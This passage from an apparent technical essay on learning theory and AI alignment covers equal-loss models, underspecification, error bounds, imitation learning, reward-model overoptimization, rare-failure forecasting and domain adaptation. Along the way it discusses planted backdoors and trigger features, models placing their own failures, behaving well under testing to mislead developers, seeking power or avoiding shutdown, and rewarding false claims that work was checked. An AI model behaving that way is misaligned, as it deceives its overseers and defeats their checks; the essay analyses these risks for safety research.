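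The same argument applies to the classifier. Let $z = x_1$ XOR $x_2$. Then $x_1 = z$ XOR $x_2$, so in a language whose basic features are $z$ and $x_2$, the intended function is the one with a trigger. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that, given the same photos, a learner would output the rival if its representation made the rival natural. The 20 bits therefore also depended on the choice of language.

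Goodman's solution was that we prefer predicates that are better "entrenched", meaning that people have used them more often in past predictions. This describes how people choose but doesn't guarantee that they choose correctly. It also doesn't transfer easily to a neural network, which has no such history of its own. A network's architecture, training algorithm and data determine which functions it learns most easily, and whether those functions match our categories is an empirical question.

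Unlike Goodman's gemologist, who cannot examine an emerald from 2030 today, developers can paint a pixel yellow and run the classifier now, but they have to think of testing that pixel. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can build in differences in behavior that no feasible test of inputs and outputs will find.

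### Language models with the same loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that differences between models with equal loss matter for language models. They measure how far a model $q$ is from the distribution $p$ of its training text by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, which equals the amount by which the model's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss. A model with zero divergence therefore generalizes perfectly in the classical sense. The paper shows that models with zero or nearly zero divergence can still differ in how they extend a rule, whether they learn from examples in a prompt, and how well they respond to fine-tuning.

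Reizinger and colleagues study rule-following with an artificial language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Its two rules are that the numbers must match and that no a may follow a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so no sentence can begin with it and it has probability zero in training. The divergence therefore doesn't depend on how a model continues it. A model could still follow the first rule by adding bb, which makes three of each letter. They call this rule extrapolation.

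They trained a small Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, on sentences of up to 256 symbols. They then tested it on eight-symbol prompts that cannot begin a sentence, as is true of all but 5 of the 256 possible strings of eight a's and b's. They also trained two versions with an extra loss term on continuations of such prompts. The extra data had unequal numbers of a's and b's in the "adversarial" version and equal numbers in the "oracle" version.

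| Training | Validation loss | Prompts continued with matching numbers | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses of the ordinary and adversarial models differ, but by less than 0.0011, the standard deviation across ordinary runs. An evaluation on new sentences would hardly distinguish a model that often extends the rule from one that never does.

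The researchers deliberately trained the adversarial model to fail, so its result shows that functions that fail this way exist and that a Transformer can learn them, but not that ordinary training finds them. An untrained model scored 0% and the loss gave no reward for extending the rule, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the ordinarily trained model's 43.7% to inductive bias. That bias evidently helped, but not enough to rely on. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) extends the idea by treating rule extrapolation as a kind of compositional generalization, since a formal language combines several rules.

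The proof at the start of this section does not apply if every string has positive probability, because then only one distribution achieves a divergence of zero. Real training text may be so varied that hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero. Reizinger and colleagues address this case by defining ε-non-identifiability. A property of $p$ is ε-non-identifiable if some model lies within a divergence of ε from $p$ but lacks the property.

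Reizinger and colleagues illustrate this with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They build on a theoretical model by Xie and colleagues, in which a hidden concept generates each training document. In that setting, a perfect copy of the training distribution provably learns from a prompt that contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues construct a flawed copy as follows.

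1. Take a prompt with $n$ worked examples, separated by a delimiter, and then a test question.
2. Find the two answers that $p$ considers most probable, and change their probabilities so that the runner-up narrowly wins. For example, 0.6 and 0.3 might become 0.449 and 0.451.
3. Leave the model unchanged everywhere else.

The spoiled copy answers the test question wrongly. Its divergence from $p$ is at most about $\ln 2$ times the probability that training text has the form of such a prompt. Under the paper's assumptions, this probability is at most $c^n$ for a prompt with $n$ examples and some constant $c$ below 1, because the delimiter must appear in exactly the right place $n$ times. With $c = 0.5$ and 20 examples, the divergence would be at most about $7 \times 10^{-7}$. So the longer the prompt, the less a wrong answer can add to the expected loss.

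The construction uses a different spoiled copy for each $n$, so it does not give a single model that fails at every length. It also proves only that such models exist. Language models do learn in context in practice, including small ones whose loss is not especially close to optimal, and Reizinger and colleagues again take this as a sign of inductive bias. But the argument does show that the critic's point about full support offers little protection in practice, because the loss constrains a model's behavior on rare inputs almost as little as on impossible ones.

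Two models can compute the same function on every possible input and differ only in their weights. For example, the toy model $f(x) = uvx$ has two weights, and setting $u = v = 1$ gives the same function as $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$. If we fine-tune both on the same example with the same step size, a small gradient step changes $uv$ by an amount proportional to $u^2 + v^2$. This sum is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second, so the second model's function changes roughly 50 times as much.

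Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Liu and colleagues embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing what it computed. The embedded model had the same pretraining loss as a large model trained in the usual way, but their accuracy differed by 10% after fine-tuning. This affects the part of Statement B about the assistant's next round of training. Even someone who knew an assistant's response to every possible prompt would not know how it would respond after an update.

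Reizinger and colleagues suggest that a property the loss doesn't determine may be determined once we consider which solutions the training algorithm can reach, so they don't conclude from any of this that behavior outside the training distribution is unpredictable. They think inductive bias works like a prior distribution over models of equal loss, and that theorists should study that prior.

### The same recipe, run many times

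One way to study these differences is to train the same model repeatedly and see how much the results vary. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer.

On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two runs agreed 93.1% of the time on average. The runs were also tested on HANS, which contains sentence pairs that defeat common shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the second's words. This fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%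 across runs. Guessing would give 50%, so a run that scored 0% was applying the shortcut every time.

The runs were reasonably consistent in five of the six main HANS categories, but in the sixth, which contains the doctor and lawyer pairs, their scores ranged from 5% to 55%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later showed that the runs that relied on the shortcut and the runs that used syntax lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

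D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this happens throughout machine learning. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a classifier trained on such photos has to use the ink to get the best possible score. We would then expect every run to fail in the same way. If the runs fail differently, the procedure could have returned a better model that did equally well in training, but nothing in the procedure favored that model.

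A simple example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration $T$ of an infection. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/T$, so the early data determine only that difference. If it is 0.2 per day, $\beta$ could be 0.3 per day with infections that last 10 days, or 0.7 per day with infections that last 2 days. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 4.5% in the second.

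D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in working systems. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 with 50 different random seeds. Its mean accuracy on ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The performance of ten versions of a system for detecting eye disease also varied more on photos from a camera model absent from training than on the standard test set. Linear models showed the effect too. Among 1,000 that predicted eye pressure from genes, accuracy for British patients was only weakly correlated (0.135) with accuracy for other patients.

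They also repeated the BERT experiment with a larger version of the model, pretraining it 5 times and fine-tuning each pretrained model 20 times. Accuracy on ordinary examples again varied by only about one percentage point, and it had almost no correlation with accuracy on HANS (0.07). The random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning both mattered, so a company that builds on someone else's pretrained model may inherit a bias toward a shortcut that no ordinary test reveals.

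### Within a single training run

BERT is tiny by today's standards, and larger models trained on far more text might settle on the better solution. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* by examining many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used OLMo3 and Apertus, model families with up to 32 billion and 70 billion weights respectively, whose developers have published the checkpoints and training data.

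Their tests are prompts where following a shallow pattern gives a different answer from doing the actual task. In one, the prompt gives the correct answers to 8 − 7, 1 + 1 and 192 − 189, which are 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. Other tests reverse the labels of movie reviews, so the model must call a good review negative, or ask about facts that sound false but are true. To avoid penalizing a model for poor formatting, the researchers mostly compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

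On the arithmetic test, the largest OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Similar switches occurred across the suite and in both model families. Larger models switched less on easy tasks but still switched on harder ones.

Wen and colleagues checked several simple explanations for the switches. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly throughout, so the models were not simply unstable. A single further training step barely changed the answers, even with a large step size, so the checkpoints were not on the verge of switching. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The training data was randomly shuffled, so changes in the training distribution cannot explain the switches.

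They describe the pretraining loss as falling gradually but do not report its value at these three checkpoints, so this compares models with equal loss less cleanly than the BERT experiments do. The finding still fits the in-context learning result well. Prompts like these are presumably very rare in ordinary text, so a model can change its answers to them completely with almost no effect on its average loss.

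Their own explanation is that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity inside the model, and that the data in each stretch of training determines which one dominates. In a small preliminary experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on data selected to favor one mechanism or the other, and its behavior stabilized in the intended direction. This supports the claim about data but doesn't show that the mechanisms compete because capacity is limited.

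The effects of these switches also persist through later training. The researchers compared a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens, which did well across their tests, with one at 4.9 trillion, which did badly. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint did much better on science questions. After general fine-tuning that included some safety examples, it was also much more robust to attacks that write the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint also outperformed the final one, so more pretraining had not improved generalization in these respects.

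Wen and colleagues tested whether five measures computed from a model's activations and gradients could predict which checkpoints would generalize. Most of the measures were meant to capture how complex the model's solution is. For each measure they picked the layer where it worked best, and the average correlations with generalization were between 0.45 and 0.54. With the same selection, the correlation was 0.4 for random numbers. Some checkpoints that generalized well had complex solutions by these measures, and others had simple ones.

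Wen and colleagues nevertheless became more optimistic about language models. They think a well-pretrained model tends to learn the general solution even when a shortcut is available, and they hope such a model would interpret flawed human supervision as its developers intend. Their best checkpoints give some support to this. However, they could identify those checkpoints only because they had written tests in which the shortcut and the intended solution give different answers.

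## Does a small expected error rule out rare or chosen failures?

Even if the deployment distribution is exactly the training distribution, so that every theorem about expected loss applies, a small expected loss still allows many serious failures at scale and doesn't limit where they occur. A model that acts on its predictions can also change the distribution of situations it encounters, even if nothing else in the world changes.

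### No failures in 100,000 tests

Suppose a company tests its assistant on 100,000 prompts from the distribution it will see in use, and the assistant never shows one customer's records to another. If the true rate of such leaks is $p$, the probability of a clean test is $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3 in 100,000, because $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3 in 100,000. At 100 million uses a day, a rate that high would mean about 3,000 leaks a day.

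The true rate may be zero, but the test can't show that. The company would need about 300 million clean tests to bring the upper limit down to one expected leak a day. Hoeffding's inequality, which also covers tests with failures, gives a much looser limit of about 0.39% here, or 390,000 leaks a day.

Making the loss reflect severity wouldn't fix this, because changing the weights doesn't add any information about how often leaks happen. If the company gave a leak a loss of 1,000,000 and an ordinary mistake a loss of 1, the same clean test would show only that the expected loss from leaks is at most 30 per use. That limit is 30 times the loss from making an ordinary mistake on every use.

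### Failures that a model could place

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes to prove that certain training methods make a model honest in all but a fraction ε of cases. The team writes that standard learning theory treats the remaining cases as randomly distributed according to the data distribution, but that in the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced model could control which cases these are.

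For example, suppose an agent writes software in runs of 1,000 steps, with an error rate of 0.001 per step. Suppose also that inserting a working backdoor takes five wrong steps in a row. If errors are independent, the probability of five in a row somewhere in a run is at most $996 \times 0.001^5$, about one in a trillion. But an agent that makes those five errors in one run out of five, and no other errors, has the same error rate and inserts a backdoor in 20% of its runs.

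A bound on the average error is correct for both agents. The first agent looks safe because its errors are independent, but the bound doesn't establish that independence. The second agent doesn't need to be scheming, since a trigger feature that appears in a fifth of the runs could produce the same pattern.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, take this into account. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developers train it through debates, in which AI systems argue over an answer and a judge decides who wins. The argument has four parts:

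1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. Playing it well implies a low rate of wrong answers.
3. The rate stays below ε during deployment.
4. An error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the fourth part, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error has the worst possible consequences, because they have no good way to tell where the training signal fails. They then try to limit the harm those errors could cause. The agent works in an offline datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacenter. The system's safety therefore depends heavily on its surroundings. They do not think the sketch yet supports a strong argument that any system is safe, partly because nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't deliberately underperforming in training.

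### Low stakes and high stakes

Buhl and colleagues rely on the distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2021. In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions can do only a little damage, so average performance over many decisions is what matters. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can be disastrous.

In the formal version, let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can change the total utility, and let $k$ be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it. With a perfect training objective, continual retraining could in principle keep the total utility over $T$ decisions within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned system would achieve. If $\rho$ is 1 unit, $k$ is 10 and $T$ is a million, this bound is about 10,000 units, ignoring the constant, or 1% of the million units at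 stake. But if one decision could destroy all million units, $\rho$ would be a million and the bound would be 10,000 times the total at stake.

Even in the low-stakes case, the guarantee is not fully proven, because the standard proofs of such limits require a convex loss. Buhl and colleagues also worry that errors in a low-stakes setting could look innocuous one at a time but add up to something harmful, which their checks on individual outputs might miss.

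High-stakes settings are also hard to test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He distinguishes safe inputs, on which developers can test a system without risking catastrophe, from dangerous inputs, which give the system a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers have to infer its behavior on dangerous inputs from its behavior on safe ones, because testing it on dangerous inputs would itself risk catastrophe.

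Developers would have to give a system about 3,000 such opportunities, and see it seize none, to show with 95% confidence that it seizes fewer than one in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 1,000, they should expect about three catastrophes during the tests.

Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, though the friend has never had one. Engineers also landed people on the moon without a practice landing. And a system only needs to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. But he expects the problem to get harder as systems become more capable, because more inputs become dangerous and fewer safe ones remain for testing. A system might also behave well on safe inputs in order to mislead its developers.

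His examples seem right to me, but we trust a friend because we know a great deal about people, and an error rate on safe inputs is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

### How small errors compound

So far the distribution has stayed fixed, but a model's own actions can change what it sees next. In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying an expert's demonstrations. If a driving model drifts toward the edge of the road, it will see views that the expert, who stayed in the lane, never recorded. Language models face a similar problem because they are pretrained to predict the next token of someone else's text, but in use they continue their own.

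Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the model errs at step $t$ in situations the expert reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of the $\epsilon_t$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$.

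Until its first mistake, the model has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's situations. The probability that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that it may be somewhere the demonstrations never covered, and in the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which is at most $T$ in total. Hence

$$\text{extra cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \cdot T = T^2\epsilon.$$

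With an error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the extra cost can reach 10. If mistakes did not affect later steps, it would be only $T\epsilon = 0.1$.

To reach 10, every run that goes wrong has to do so at the first step. The model errs there in 10% of runs, an average of 0.001 per step, and each of those runs then goes wrong for all 100 steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites a less extreme example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. The model is given the correct previous item in training but its own output in use. With the same numbers, the formula for this example gives about 4.7 mistakes, still 47 times as many as $T\epsilon$.

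The extra cost can't exceed $T$, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the two are equal at 1,000 steps, and for any longer task the bound is vacuous because it is just $T$, which is already true of any policy.

The extra cost depends heavily on whether the model can recover from its mistakes. Suppose one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error in the situations the model itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects data from those situations by letting the model act and asking the expert what it should have done. If $u$ is 2, the bound in our example falls to 0.2. An agent can usually recover from misspelling a variable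 but not from deleting the only copy of a database, in which case $u$ can be as large as $T$.

### A better bound for imitation

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the total error of plain imitation can grow only linearly with the length of the task, rather than quadratically, without further queries to the expert. The model must be trained with the logarithmic loss, which is also used in pretraining, and must use the same weights at every step. The result also requires a deterministic expert that the model class can represent exactly.

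The newer analysis treats a whole demonstration as one example. Suppose a class of $|\Pi|$ possible policies contains the expert and there are $n$ demonstrations. The older analysis bounds the error per step by roughly $\ln|\Pi|/n$ and multiplies it by $T^2$. The newer one bounds the probability of any deviation during a whole run by roughly the same number, but multiplies it by only $T$. If $\ln|\Pi|/n$ is 0.001 and $T$ is 100, the bound on the total loss relative to the expert falls from 10 to 0.1, ignoring constants.

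Both steps of the older argument are tight on their own, but their worst cases don't occur together. Someone who knows only that the average error per step is 0.001 still can't rule out an extra cost of 10, because the example with that cost has the same average error. The average is therefore a poor summary of what the demonstrations establish.

Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for experts that act randomly, though a condition similar to recoverability can remove it. This matters for language models because human text has many possible continuations. In their small experiments with language generation, performance depended little on length, with some complications.

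The situation can be much worse when actions are continuous, as in steering a robot arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives apparently benign settings in which the learner's error when it acts grows exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the expert's situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that no change to the learning procedure avoids this, and instead studies changes to how the data is collected and how the robot executes its actions. An assistant that works through text chooses among discrete tokens, so the milder results are probably the relevant ones.

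### Optimizing a learned reward

Reinforcement learning can shift the distribution more, because it searches for outputs that score well. People can't score every answer a language model produces in training, so developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Regret is how far the resulting model's true reward falls below the best achievable true reward.

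Suppose a reward model correctly scores ordinary answers at 0.5. One in 1,000 answers in its data includes a false claim that the work was checked. These answers should score 0, but the reward model gives them 1. The reward model's average error on this data is only 0.001. A language model that maximizes the score will make the false claim every time, so its true reward is 0 and its regret is 0.5.

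Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. If some policy has high regret and everything it does has a total probability below ε in the reward model's data, then a reward model can have an average error of at most ε and still make that policy optimal. The reward model only has to overrate what that policy does, and those cases are too rare in the data to raise the average error much.

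They also prove a positive result. If the data gives every situation and action some positive probability, a sufficiently small average error does guarantee low regret. We can see why in the case of a single choice. Let $d$ be the lowest probability of any answer in the data, and let ε be the average error. The errors on the best answer and on the chosen answer can then add up to at most $\epsilon/d$. The chosen answer scores at least as high as the best one, so its true reward can be lower by at most that sum:

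$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\epsilon}{d}.$$

If no answer has a probability below 0.001, an average error of 0.00001 limits the regret to 0.01. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different 100-token answers, so at least one has a probability of $10^{-470}$ or less. No realistic reward model could have an error small enough for the guarantee to apply.

Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist with such penalties. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, β = 0.1 raises the rate of false claims from 0.1% to 13%, and a weaker penalty of β = 0.05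 raises it to 96%. A strong enough penalty would keep the rate low but would also limit what the model can learn from the reward.

*CriticHack* (2026) describes a reward model that judges robots from images. Its overall accuracy hid poor performance on the outcomes that optimization made more common. For language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained on it. Part of the reason may be which answers people use to measure accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks often use answers from other sources, while training applies the reward model only to answers from the current policy.

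Some measures of error avoid the problem. *STARC* (2023) defines distances between reward functions that bound the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is necessary and sufficient for low regret. But calculating these distances requires the true reward function, which developers don't have when they are trying to learn it from human judgments.

### Forecasting rare failures

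The best reply is that a test with no failures contains more information than its score. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a language model's answers are random, so a query that produced a refusal once may still produce a harmful answer one time in 1,000. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, and measure it by sampling many answers or by computing the probability the model gives to a particular harmful one.

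Even rare failures can become likely over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer (its elicitation probability), the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. Often, though, a few queries account for most of the risk, so Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. They convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

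For instance, suppose the highest elicitation probability $p$ is typically 0.0001 among 100 queries and 0.001 among 1,000. The values of $-\ln p$ are 9.21 and 6.91, so ten times as many queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by 0.75. Extending the line to 100,000 queries gives $6.91 \times 0.75^2 \approx 3.89$, or a probability of about 2%. A developer can make this forecast without having seen any harmful answers.

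Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with 100 to 1,000 test queries and up to 90,000 simulated deployment queries in most experiments. One set of queries asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another tested whether different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would lead the model to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

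| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, dangerous substances | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, although 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. The share was 86% with 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

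*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed to measure the elicitation probabilities themselves. Its method modifies a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, this can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

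These methods substantially weaken the argument from the 100,000 clean tests. Going from 100,000 tests to 100 million uses is a thousandfold increase, about the largest that Jones and colleagues tested, though they started from much smaller samples. A company that measured elicitation probabilities would know considerably more about its leak rate than an upper bound of 3 in 100,000.

But the forecasts assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between the two, and they note that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. The assumption would also fail if the model detected that it was being tested.

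The method can fail even without a shift. Suppose one query in a million contains a trigger that makes the model misbehave every time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of including one. If it doesn't, the ten highest scores all come from queries without the trigger, so the line fitted to them can't account for the 100 failures the trigger would cause in a day of 100 million queries.

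## When do guarantees survive a change of distribution?

Every guarantee so far assumes that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the training or test examples. Domain adaptation is the branch of learning theory that drops this assumption. It studies how to bound $L_{D'}(f) - L_D(f)$, a difference that even an exact generalization bound does not limit. All its guarantees require some relation between the two distributions, so their value for alignment depends on whether developers can check that the relation holds.

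### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result for classifiers with two possible answers. For every hypothesis $h$ in the class,

$$L_{D'}(h) \le L_D(h) + \mathrm{disc}(D, D') + \lambda.$$

Any two hypotheses in the class disagree at some rate in training and at some rate in deployment. The discrepancy, $\mathrm{disc}(D,D')$, is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair, so it lies between 0 and 1. The term λ is the sum of training error and deployment error for the hypothesis $h^*$ that minimizes that sum.

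The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$. In deployment, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $\mathrm{disc}(D,D')$ more often in deployment than in training. In training, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which has probability at most $L_D(h) + L_D(h^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound, because the training and deployment errors of $h^*$ sum to λ.

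Developers can estimate the discrepancy without labels from deployment, since it depends only on whether hypotheses agree. The usual method is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The more accurate the classifier is, the larger the discrepancy. But the estimate requires a lot of data if the hypothesis class is rich. With a million unlabeled inputs from each distribution, the theorem allows for a sampling error of about 0.07 if the VC dimension is 10. If the VC dimension is a million, bringing this allowance below 1 takes about 670 million inputs from each distribution.

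Aaronson and colleagues point out that the discrepancy can also be as large as possible when the shift is harmless. In the cat and dog example, suppose the pixel is yellow in every deployment photo. A network that ignores the pixel is as accurate in deployment as in training. But if the class also contains the XOR rival, the two hypotheses always agree in training and never in deployment, so the discrepancy is 1. The bound is then vacuous for every hypothesis in the class, including the one that is always right.

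### Why λ is out of reach

λ is large when the correct answers themselves conflict. Imagine that the same drug advertisements make up a tenth of the mail at a law firm and at a hospital. The firm considers them spam, and the hospital's pharmacy needs them. A filter that sees only the message has to make mistakes at one office or the other, and its two error rates add up to at least 0.1. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) draws the general lesson that adaptation cannot succeed when λ is large.

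Measuring λ requires knowing the error of $h^*$ in deployment, which requires correct answers for deployment inputs. Developers who had enough of those answers could test the model on them and wouldn't need the bound. Other bounds have similar problems. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) notes that a 2009 bound contains a term that nobody can estimate, so users have to assume it is low.

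A few labeled deployment examples help. Suppose developers train a model to minimize a weighted average of its errors, with weight α on deployment examples and 1 − α on training examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues show that the expected value of this average differs from the deployment error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\mathrm{disc} + \lambda)$. If the discrepancy and λ add up to 0.5 and α is 0.9, the difference is at most 0.05. But with α that high, the average depends mostly on the small deployment sample, which makes it noisier.

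Reducing the discrepancy directly can make predictions worse. Many methods train a network to represent inputs from both distributions in the same way. In the extreme case, the network maps every message to the same point. The discrepancy is then 0, but a spam filter that uses this representation must give every message the same answer. If 30% of one office's mail and 70% of the other's is spam, the filter's error rates at the two offices always add up to 1. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* derives a lower limit on this sum for all methods of this kind.

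For an assistant's honesty, λ may be a smaller problem than the discrepancy. Developers want honest answers in both training and deployment, and some choice of weights presumably produces them, which would make λ small. But the same class contains models that are honest only when a certain cue is present. If the cue is always present in training and never in deployment, the discrepancy is close to 1.

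### Can a better algorithm avoid these terms?

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no algorithm can do without either term if it has no labels from deployment. This holds even if the algorithm can assume covariate shift, which means that the correct answer for each input is the same in training and deployment and only the frequencies of inputs change.

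In one of their examples, the inputs are closely spaced points on a line, and each hypothesis answers 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it. Training uses only the odd-numbered points, whose correct answers are all 0. Deployment uses only the even-numbered points. Any stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of each set, so the discrepancy is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both distributions. But the correct answer for the even-numbered points could be 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, and the learner gets the same data in both cases. Its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

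A similar construction shows that a small λ is not enough if the discrepancy is large. A small discrepancy and a small λ are enough together, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing.

A popular remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble deployment inputs. The paper on impossibility theorems gives an example in which this can make every prediction wrong. Training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. Among classifiers that predict 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it, the best has a cutoff of 0.7 and an error of 10%. In deployment, all inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The training examples in that range have the answer 1, so re-weighting moves the cutoff up to 1. If the answer in deployment is also 1, the re-weighted classifier makes no errors and the ordinary one is always wrong. If the answer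 has changed to 0, the reverse is true. Unlabeled inputs can't show which case holds.

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even with very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where most of these examples can be unlabeled deployment inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect than labeled ones.

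One can object that nature rarely alternates labels between odd and even points. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, call several of the classical bounds overly pessimistic for this kind of reason. They assume instead that nature draws the training distribution, the deployment distribution and the correct rule from a known prior, and they average the error over all three. The best learner then gives each input the answer that is most probable given the data, and its average error is

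$$1 - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D'}\left[\max_y \Pr(y \mid x, \text{data})\right].$$

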